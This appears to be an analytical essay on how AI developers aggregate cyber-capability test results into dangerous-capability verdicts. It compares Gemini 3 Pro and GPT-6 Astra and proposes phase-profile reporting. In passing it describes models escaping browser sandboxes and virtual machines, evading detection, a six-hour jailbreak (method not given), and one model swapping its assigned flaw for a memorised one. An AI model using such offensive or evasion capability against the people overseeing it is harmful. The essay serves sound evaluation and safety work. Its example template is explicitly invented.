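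Readers can also infer little about reliability from the score of 11 out of 12. If the model made 75 attempts at each of the 12 challenges, or 900 in total, it could have succeeded once at each of the 11 it solved, for a success rate of 1.2%, or every time, for a rate of 92% (own calculation). The running example's phase scores are shares of attempts, so an evaluator can't compare them with Google's 0.92, which is a share of challenges. Google would help readers by publishing the number of successful attempts for each challenge, which it must already have.

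### Why Google did not average the two sets

An average would let skill at separate tasks make up for failure at whole attacks. But whole attacks already include such tasks, since a model must find its way around the network and exploit a weakness to complete one. Averaging would therefore count those skills twice and hide the model's inability to combine them.

Gemini 3 Pro had also solved all but one of the hard challenges in the first set, and solving the last one would have added only 0.04 to the mean of the two rates. If evaluators kept averaging the rates, later models could gain almost nothing from the first set, which makes up half of the composite score.

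Google used the first set to trigger the warning, then used the second to help determine whether the model had reached the level the warning was about. This sequence suits a threshold that only a model able to carry out a whole attack could meet.

But Google's threshold does not clearly require that. It concerns the help a model gives attackers, and Google writes that even partial automation of key skills can reduce the resources a sophisticated attack requires. A skilled group might save a lot of time with a model that solves 11 of 12 hard single tasks, even if the model could never complete an attack alone. A score of zero out of 13 is weak evidence against such a time saving.

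Google interpreted the test results using its estimates of what past attacks cost and how much of the work AI might automate. But it did not publish how much it expected Gemini 3 Pro to reduce the cost of an attack, or how large a reduction would have counted as critical. The verdict may well be right, but it depends more on the experts' judgement than it appears from the score of zero on the second set.

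Google could also have put Gemini 3 Pro's cyber abilities in its "cannot rule out" category, but it did not. It had at first put Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in that category for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear risks, then cleared the model after further analysis.

### GPT-6 Astra: from doubt to Critical

OpenAI did use it for Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical and called its evaluations preliminary. Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that Astra had "reached critical hacking abilities" in safety testing. The report presented an undetermined verdict as a crossing three weeks before OpenAI declared one.

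A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can either exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems or carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish. By 1 September OpenAI had more evidence and concluded that Astra met the threshold. It did not say which condition Astra met, but its explanation closely follows the wording of the first.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. The benchmark gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets towards a working exploit. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model has five attempts at each flaw and earns full marks for that flaw if any attempt achieves full control of the program's execution.

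OpenAI suspected that memory had inflated the score. In one attempt, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra gained full control much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, and used far fewer tokens. It also found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported.

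The new set addresses the problem of memory well, but it cannot show breadth, because all 20 flaws are in one program and the threshold requires "many" systems. The results are better evidence of what Astra can do to V8 than of what it can do to a mail server or a power company's control software.

OpenAI's Sandbox Bench covers more programs, with 22 targets modelled on software that OpenAI uses internally. All but one of the flaws were previously unknown. Astra succeeded on 10 targets and Sol on one. Astra's successes were on four of five runtimes (which execute code), five of 14 file parsers and one of three network proxies. Pooling all 22 targets gives Astra a success rate of 0.45, averaging the rates for the three kinds of target gives 0.50, and taking the lowest of the three gives 0.33 (own calculation). Only taking the highest, 0.80, would put Astra above a cut-off of 0.60.

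The strongest evidence for the first condition comes from two long tests that OpenAI's experts supervised. In the first, the experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, ordinary research tools and a goal, and let it run up to 64 helper agents at once. After 29 hours it had a working attack that escaped the browser's sandbox. The experts then found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections, and asked Astra to adapt the attack. It succeeded 12 hours later. In the second test, on a well-defended operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's rights to full control within 12 hours.

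### An outside test with a different limit

Irregular, the security company that had worked with AISI on token budgets, also tested Astra before release. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on FrontierCyber, which uses current, real software and hardware with no planted flaws. The model found several previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used database. But it never succeeded against a fully hardened target and solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category.

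These findings seem to conflict with OpenAI's successful browser attack. Irregular also had Astra attack a common browser's JavaScript engine, but with the content sandbox switched off. It notes that a complete attack would need another flaw to escape the sandbox. The two teams may mean different things by "hardened", or OpenAI's longer test may have revealed ability that Irregular's did not. OpenAI treats all its test results as a lower bound on what the model can do. With only seven challenges in the hardest category, zero successes would also be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 35% (own calculation, one-sided 95% bound).

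| Part of the first condition | Evidence that Astra meets it | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Finds unknown flaws and builds exploits | Successes in OpenAI's and Irregular's tests | Little |
| Flaws of every severity | Several severe flaws and at least one more limited one | The system card does not sort them by severity |
| Many hardened critical systems | One browser and one operating system, plus successes on less protected targets | Irregular found no success against fully hardened targets |
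| No human intervention | Experts supervised for safety and checked results, but gave no technical ideas | They told Astra to adapt the browser attack to the public version |

The main doubt is what counts as "many". An evaluator who accepts a browser and an operating system as representative of well-defended software would find the condition satisfied, but one who wants successes on ten separate hardened systems would not. OpenAI's reading is reasonable for a rule meant to trigger safeguards, because browsers and operating systems are among the most heavily defended software, and a model that breaks both can probably break more. But this is a judgement about how far two successes generalize, which more runs on the same browser would not test.

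### Would a rule requiring both conditions agree?

The evidence for the second condition comes mostly from Irregular. Its CyScenarioBench sets long attack scenarios in which a model has to plan, adapt and recover from mistakes. Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 59%. Sol had solved six, with an average of 27%. On shorter tasks, Astra succeeded every time at simulated network attacks but only 52% of the time at avoiding detection, almost the same as Sol.

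These are strong results for whole attacks, but OpenAI's condition also requires that the strategy be new, that the target be hardened and that the model be given only a high-level goal. Irregular does not claim that the scenarios met all three requirements, and its finding about fully hardened targets is evidence against the second. OpenAI's browser and operating system tests started from a broad goal, but each covered a single piece of software rather than a whole operation against an organisation.

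A rule requiring both conditions would therefore probably have produced a different verdict. On the published evidence, the most defensible result would have been "undetermined", similar to OpenAI's position on 7 August. This is an inference, and OpenAI may have unpublished results that support the second condition. The practical difference might have been small at first, because OpenAI had already tightened its controls while it was unsure.

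How the scenarios are scored could also change such a verdict. With the running example's cut-off of 0.60, Astra would pass if scored by the share of scenarios it solved at least once (0.90) but fail if scored by its average success rate (0.59). The verdict would again depend on whether "can" means succeeding once or most of the time.

An either-or rule raises the risk of a false alarm because an error on either condition can trigger it. If the test for each condition wrongly gave "met" 5% of the time, and the errors were independent, the combined rule would give a false alarm 9.75% of the time (own calculation). This matters little for Astra, because two complete attacks on real, well-defended software are hard to explain as luck.

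Nor did the verdict come from a common cut-off.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol, rated High | GPT-6 Astra, rated Critical |
|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench: analysing programs without source code, best of four attempts | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Sandbox Bench | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| FrontierCyber | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| CyScenarioBench, solved at least once | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| CyScenarioBench, average success rate | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Evasion tasks, average success rate | 0.51 | 0.52 |

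At 0.60, both models would cross on the first and fourth tests and neither would on the others, so this cut-off would not separate them (own calculation). Other cut-offs would separate them on some tests, but an evaluator who chose those cut-offs after seeing the scores would only be reproducing OpenAI's verdict. Astra improved on every test, though by only one percentage point on evasion. This supports the claim that Astra is more capable than Sol, but it cannot show that the boundary between High and Critical falls between them.

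The cyber verdicts on Gemini 3 Pro and Astra also differ for reasons other than the rule. If Google had accepted success on either of its sets, Gemini 3 Pro's 0.92 on single skills would have crossed a cut-off of 0.60. If OpenAI had looked only at whole attacks, Astra would still have had successes in nine scenarios, while Gemini 3 Pro had none in its 13 challenges. The models faced different challenges, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but a gap this wide probably reflects a real difference in ability.

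### How OpenAI decides on High

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. In the Astra system card, OpenAI names two automated tests it had used to assess that level, an internal set of capture-the-flag challenges and CVE-Bench, and retires both because models had become too good at them. The card gives no pass mark for either test and does not state whether a model had to pass both to be treated as High.

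OpenAI is more explicit about biology, where Astra also received a High rating. It ran four tests of laboratory troubleshooting and compared Astra's score on each with a score based on human experts. It calls these expert-based scores indicative thresholds, and they work as cut-offs. Because Astra refused some questions, OpenAI also calculated each of Astra's scores with refusals counted as successes.

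| Biology test | Cut-off | Reported score | Refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four tests when refusals were counted as successes, and OpenAI concluded that it should treat the model as High as a precaution. With the reported scores, Astra passed only two. A rule requiring all four passes would give "not High" under either scoring method, while a rule requiring a majority would give "High" only when refusals count as successes (own calculation). OpenAI did not make "three out of four" a general rule, and it also considers laboratory studies and outside tests.

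OpenAI may soon drop two of the tests that Astra passed, tacit knowledge and unpublished protocols, because they may have become too easy for models. Astra would then have passed one of the two remaining tests. The choice of tests can therefore affect the verdict as much as the pass marks do, as it did when Google's pooled score included the easier challenges. OpenAI described the High rating as "precautionary", which is easier to defend than a claim that the tests had proved it.

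### Later verdicts

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, examines the cyber threshold separately and includes sections on elicitation and independent testing. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi notes that Google's summary "cannot rule out various thresholds". Google had not used that category for any risk in its final verdicts on Gemini 3 Pro. The remark does not identify the thresholds, so it is not evidence that Argon's cyber verdict has changed. If cyber is among them, Google will have moved from "not reached" to "undetermined" in 11 months.

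OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical in November, but this adds less to the comparison than a verdict on an unrelated model would, because GPT-6 Cyber is Astra with further training. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, was rated High, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a specified flaw on a remote target, up from 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. Both scores are below 0.60, which is another sign that OpenAI does not separate High from Critical by a fixed success rate of that kind.

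The new model strengthens the case for the first condition. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's developer, rated as high severity. The researchers also developed working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. International Business Times adds that 588 of those flaws were previously unknown, but independent verification remains limited. Mozilla has confirmed the value of the Firefox findings and released fixes for many of the flaws.

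Most of these hundreds of flaws, however, are in just two systems, a browser and an operating system kernel. OpenAI's experts had used the same two kinds of software for Astra. OpenAI also reports success against a third kind of hardened target: agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other models escaped from isolated virtual machines and ran code on the computers hosting them. An evaluator who doubted that Astra's two successes amounted to "many" would have more reason to accept the Critical rating for GPT-6 Cyber. But the condition also depends on how much GPT-6 Cyber could have done alone, and these counts don't show that because people and other models took part in the work.

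## Reporting the phase profile with the verdict

Outsiders can recalculate the verdicts on Gemini 3 Pro and Astra under other aggregation rules only because Google and OpenAI published several results separately instead of a single composite score. Evaluators who calculate a composite already have the scores needed for a phase profile.

### How much an average can hide

A table by Anterola and colleagues seems to show that a composite loses information about how often models complete an attack. GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview both average about 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, but GPT-5.5 completes it in two of ten runs and Mythos in six.

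AISI allowed both models up to 100 million tokens per run, but the table mixes two Mythos checkpoints. It pairs the newer version's six completions with the older version's average from AISI's April report. AISI shows the newer version's average only in a chart. An average of 22 steps also seems too low for the newer version. Ten runs at that average total 220 steps, and the six completions account for 192, so the four failed runs would have averaged only seven. Claude Opus 4.6, a weaker model that never finished, averaged 16. If the newer version's failed runs got about as far as the older one's, its overall average would be about 26 (own calculations).

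Other readers have confused the two versions. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, the newer version is the one Anthropic gave its partners on 7 April. Some people who thought Mythos was barely better than GPT-5.5 were relying on tests of the older version.

GPT-5.5's count is also less certain than it looks. Anterola and colleagues cite OpenAI's system card, where OpenAI reports one completion in ten runs, but AISI's own accounts give two or three. AISI had access to a launch version of the model and to one that refused fewer cyber requests. In the card, OpenAI doesn't say which version AISI tested on the range or give an average number of steps, so readers can't use the card to check the pairing of 22 steps with two completions.

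| Completions by GPT-5.5 | Source of the count | Chance of a gap at least this large from Mythos's six of ten, if both models were equally good (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | OpenAI's system card | 6% |
| 2 of 10 | AISI's April announcement | 17% |
| 3 of 10 | AISI's May post | 37% |

Ten runs per model are too few to settle which one completes the range more reliably, even with the count least favourable to GPT-5.5.

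The point about averages holds beyond these two models. Ten runs that average 22 steps can include anywhere from zero to six completions. A model that stopped at step 22 every time would have none, while one that finished six runs and completed seven steps in each of the other four would have six. Only the second would meet the minimum standard that Anterola and colleagues propose, which requires at least one completion.

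### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Skills can also improve at different speeds. Epoch AI distinguishes finding a weakness in software (vulnerability discovery) from turning a known weakness into a working attack (exploit development). It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit development, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

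The evidence on discovery is harder to interpret. Recorded serious vulnerabilities across 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, so earlier models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The library's lead maintainer saw no sign that the model found more than earlier tools had. Epoch AI concludes that the gain in exploit development was large, but that the gain in discovery on a fixed budget is unclear.

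Exploit development itself has stages that a single score would merge. Anthropic reports that, on the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, every model could trigger the flaws it was given, but only models since Claude Opus 4.6 made any progress towards an exploit. Mythos Preview gained full control of the program's execution with 21 of the flaws, while no other model in the comparison did so with any. An evaluator who tested only whether models could trigger the flaws would have found no difference between the models.

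Anterola and colleagues propose separate levels for discovery and end-to-end attacks, because progress on one need not mean progress on the other. They note that a group of AI agents had already found 203 confirmed, previously unknown flaws in open-source software, which meets the discovery level but not the attack level. For the discovery level, they suggest CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 past flaws, but it gives the model a description of each flaw and so tests reproduction more than discovery. They also put the best success rate at about 20%, while Epoch AI lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 74% and suspects that the benchmark has become too easy.

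### The case for publishing each phase

The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2008) gives arguments for and against composites. A composite can summarise a complicated subject for decision-makers, is easier to read than a long list of measures, and helps the public follow progress. It can also mislead if it is badly built, hide a serious failing in one area, or be used to support a policy that someone already favoured. The handbook treats a composite as a starting point and recommends breaking it down to show what drives the result.

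Much of the handbook is about comparing countries, where the worry is that good results in some areas will hide a weakness in another. A composite of cyber scores can also hide a dangerous strength. If the composite is the minimum of the phase scores, for example, a model that is excellent at initial access but weak in another phase gets a low score.

A profile shows where the model gets stuck. The older Mythos version never completed Cooling Tower, AISI's range for attacks on industrial control systems. AISI reported that the model got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the result reveals little about its ability to attack the industrial part. Without that detail, readers could conclude that the model was bad at attacking such systems.

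A phase profile can help developers choose safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum advises them to find the steps that hold attackers back, which may be at any stage, and to concentrate on stopping the model from helping with those. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-5.5. In long tests on real software, the model searched widely but was poor at judging which leads to pursue and at turning crashes into controlled exploits. OpenAI treated this as evidence that the model was High but not Critical. It also used its capability tests to guide its safeguards, which target large-scale automated vulnerability research and exploit chaining. It restricts both for users outside its programme for verified defenders.

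Readers who prefer a different aggregation rule also need the separate results. Epoch AI could not include the newer Mythos version's three completions of Cooling Tower in its index because the index uses average steps and AISI had not published that average. Booz Allen, by contrast, lists both component scores for its Cyber Weapon Index, so anyone can change the weights.

Finally, a composite can stay the same while the model's phase scores change. Suppose a successor to the running example scored 0.70 at reconnaissance instead of 0.90, and 0.65 at lateral movement instead of 0.45. The plain average would still be 0.68, but the minimum would rise to 0.60 and its verdict would change to "crossed". The overall pass rate on OpenAI's own cyber range also doesn't show which results changed. The share of its 15 scenarios that a model passed fell from 80% for GPT-5.3-Codex to 73% for GPT-5.4, then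 rose to 93% for GPT-5.5. The scenario list shows that the fall came from a single scenario, about getting past a firewall. GPT-5.5 passed that scenario and two that both earlier models had failed, one of which required it to avoid an active detection system.

### Objections to profiles

A developer has to decide whether to apply safeguards, and the five phase scores alone do not settle that decision. If the profile replaced the verdict, a developer could point to one weak phase and put off acting. The verdict is therefore worth keeping, but the developer can commit to acting on one rule and still publish the scores behind it so that others can apply a different rule.

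Noise is a more serious problem. If an evaluator tested the running example's model twice under identical conditions, with 20 attempts per phase, at least one of the five phase scores would differ by 0.30 or more about a quarter of the time (own calculation). Such a change could be presented as progress in safety by a company or as a new danger by a critic. Intervals help, but only if readers also know how many comparisons the writer looked at. Evaluators should therefore name the comparisons that matter before testing and retest any phase that shows another striking difference.

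Phase profiles can also overstate a model's ability because they leave out the skill of linking phases together. On separate tasks from Irregular, GPT-5.5 succeeded 98% of the time at simulated network attacks, 92% at vulnerability research and exploitation, and 54% at evasion. If these were three independent phases of one attack, it would complete the attack 49% of the time (own calculation). On Irregular's long scenarios, its average success rate was 26%. The scenarios may contain harder tasks, so the gap can't be attributed to linking skill alone, but the separate scores would have been a poor predictor of success on whole attacks.

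*AgentCyberRange* (2026) also argues for testing more than isolated skills. It tested six AI systems with matched prompts and budgets on an open set of practice networks. The systems could find flaws, exploit them and extend a break-in, but were not yet reliable from start to finish. A profile should therefore include a full-chain result next to the phase scores, or state that nobody ran the full chain.

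Detailed results might also help attackers, for example by showing them which model is best at the phase they find hardest. This concern is strongest for models that anyone can use, although attackers can also test those themselves. A success rate for "lateral movement" reveals far less than the task, the prompt or the flaw involved, and evaluators can share those privately with a government institute. OpenAI already publishes a safeguard test result without the method. Its GPT-5.5 card discloses that AISI needed six hours of expert work to develop a jailbreak, a way round the model's protections, that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, but it does not explain how. Phase scores deserve at least that much openness, but an evaluator might reasonably delay publishing details of unfixed flaws.

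### A template, filled in

The running example fits on a page. Its scores, and the test conditions and full-chain runs below, are invented. The last column of the first table gives the odds factor that would bring each phase to the cut-off. This factor is below 1 for phases that already score above the cut-off.

| Phase | Successes and attempts | Phase score | 95% exact interval | Odds factor to reach 0.60 (own calculation) |
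|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 18 of 20 | 0.90 | 0.68 to 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Initial access | 15 of 20 | 0.75 | 0.51 to 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Privilege escalation | 12 of 20 | 0.60 | 0.36 to 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Lateral movement | 9 of 20 | 0.45 | 0.23 to 0.68 | 1.83 |
| Final objective | 14 of 20 | 0.70 | 0.46 to 0.88 | 0.64 |

The second table records how the evaluator obtained these scores and what would count as a crossing.

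| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | One checkpoint, identified by a code and date, used for every test |
| Tasks | 20 different tasks per phase, one attempt at each |
| Budget and tools | 50 million tokens per attempt; the same agent software throughout |
| Refusals and cheating | Safeguards switched off; no refusals; the evaluator read the record of every success and found no shortcuts |
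| Stopping rule | All 100 phase attempts and ten full-chain runs, whatever the early results |
| Full-chain result | 1 of 10 runs completed; 95% exact interval 0.00 to 0.45 |
| Rule fixed in advance | Plain mean, equal weights; a score of at least 0.60 counts as a crossing |
| Plausible range of odds factors, fixed in advance | 1 to 3 |
| Verdict | Crossed under the rule fixed in advance; not crossed under the minimum |

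The stopping rule needs its own line because evaluators who use a tool such as AISI's optstop do not run a fixed number of attempts.

The third table shows how easily the verdict changes.

| Rule | Composite score | Verdict | Repeat tests with the opposite verdict | Break-even weight on lateral movement | Break-even odds factor, all phases (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.68 | Crossed | About 3% | 0.48 | 0.68 |
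| Weighted mean, 0.40 on lateral movement | 0.62 | Crossed | About 33% | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Minimum | 0.45 | Not crossed | About 7% | None | 1.83 |

The break-even weights assume that the other four phases share the remaining weight equally. The minimum has no break-even weight because it ignores weights. Within the range of odds factors fixed in advance, the verdicts under the two means stay the same, but the verdict under the minimum changes.

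If the phases were independent, the model would complete about 13% of whole attacks. It completed one of ten full-chain runs, which fits 13% well but also fits a rate of 1% or 40%, so the evaluator can't use this result to confirm that the phases are independent.

"Fixed in advance" is the only entry readers can't check from the numbers. A developer could make it credible by giving an outside institute a dated copy of the plan before testing. If the rule then turned out to fit the threshold poorly, the developer could still change it, as long as it reported the verdict under the old rule first and explained the change.

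### What developers and AISI publish now

Two reports from April 2026 show how much of the template is already normal practice: OpenAI's account of GPT-5.5 on the company's own cyber range, and AISI's first post on Mythos Preview and The Last Ones.

| Template item | OpenAI, own cyber range | AISI, The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| Results by scenario or phase | Pass or fail for each of 15 scenarios | Average steps, with milestones marked on a chart |
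| Number of attempts | 16 per scenario | 10, with the lower numbers for some older models also given |
| Number of successes | Only whether there was at least one | 3 full completions |
| Token budget | Not given with the results | 100 million |
| Interval | None | None; the chart shades the range from worst run to best |
| Rule for combining results | Share of scenarios passed | Average steps and number of completions |
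| Cut-off | None | None, and no verdict on a developer's threshold |
| Break-even values | None | None |

OpenAI's scenario list shows changes between models but, like Google's count of solved challenges, omits the number of successful attempts, which would take up no more space than the word "pass".

AISI reports attempts and budgets better, so readers can calculate intervals for its completions. It could also publish the number of steps reached in each run, because readers can't tell from the average of 22 where the seven failed runs stopped. Its tables could each name the checkpoint tested. AISI warned in May that later versions of one model can differ noticeably, but it still uses the same name for both sets of Mythos results.

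Some reports do include uncertainty. In the same system card, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of AISI's shorter expert-level tasks within five attempts, plus or minus 12.9 percentage points. That interval extends above 100%, which is impossible. The figures match 19 of 21 tasks, for which an exact interval would be 70% to 99% (own calculation). The card gives no interval for the single completion of AISI's range, where the uncertainty is greater.

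Anthropic has published an unusually detailed measure of reliability. It ran three models 50 times on each of 18 flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine and charted the success rate for each flaw. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview succeeded in all 50 trials on seven of the flaws, while Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so on only one. Readers can use these rates to apply either meaning of "can", succeeding once or succeeding every time. But the results cover one skill in one program, so they fill only one row of a profile.

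Naming the test would also help readers compare results. Google said only that an outside partner made its harder set of challenges for Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI identifies the set as CyScenarioBench, the Irregular benchmark that OpenAI used for GPT-5.5 and Astra, and says Irregular confirmed that results from different developers are comparable. The scores of zero out of 13 for Gemini 3 Pro, seven out of 11 for GPT-5.5 and nine out of ten for Astra therefore seem to come from the same benchmark. The number of challenges differs, however, so readers would still need to know which ones the three sets share.
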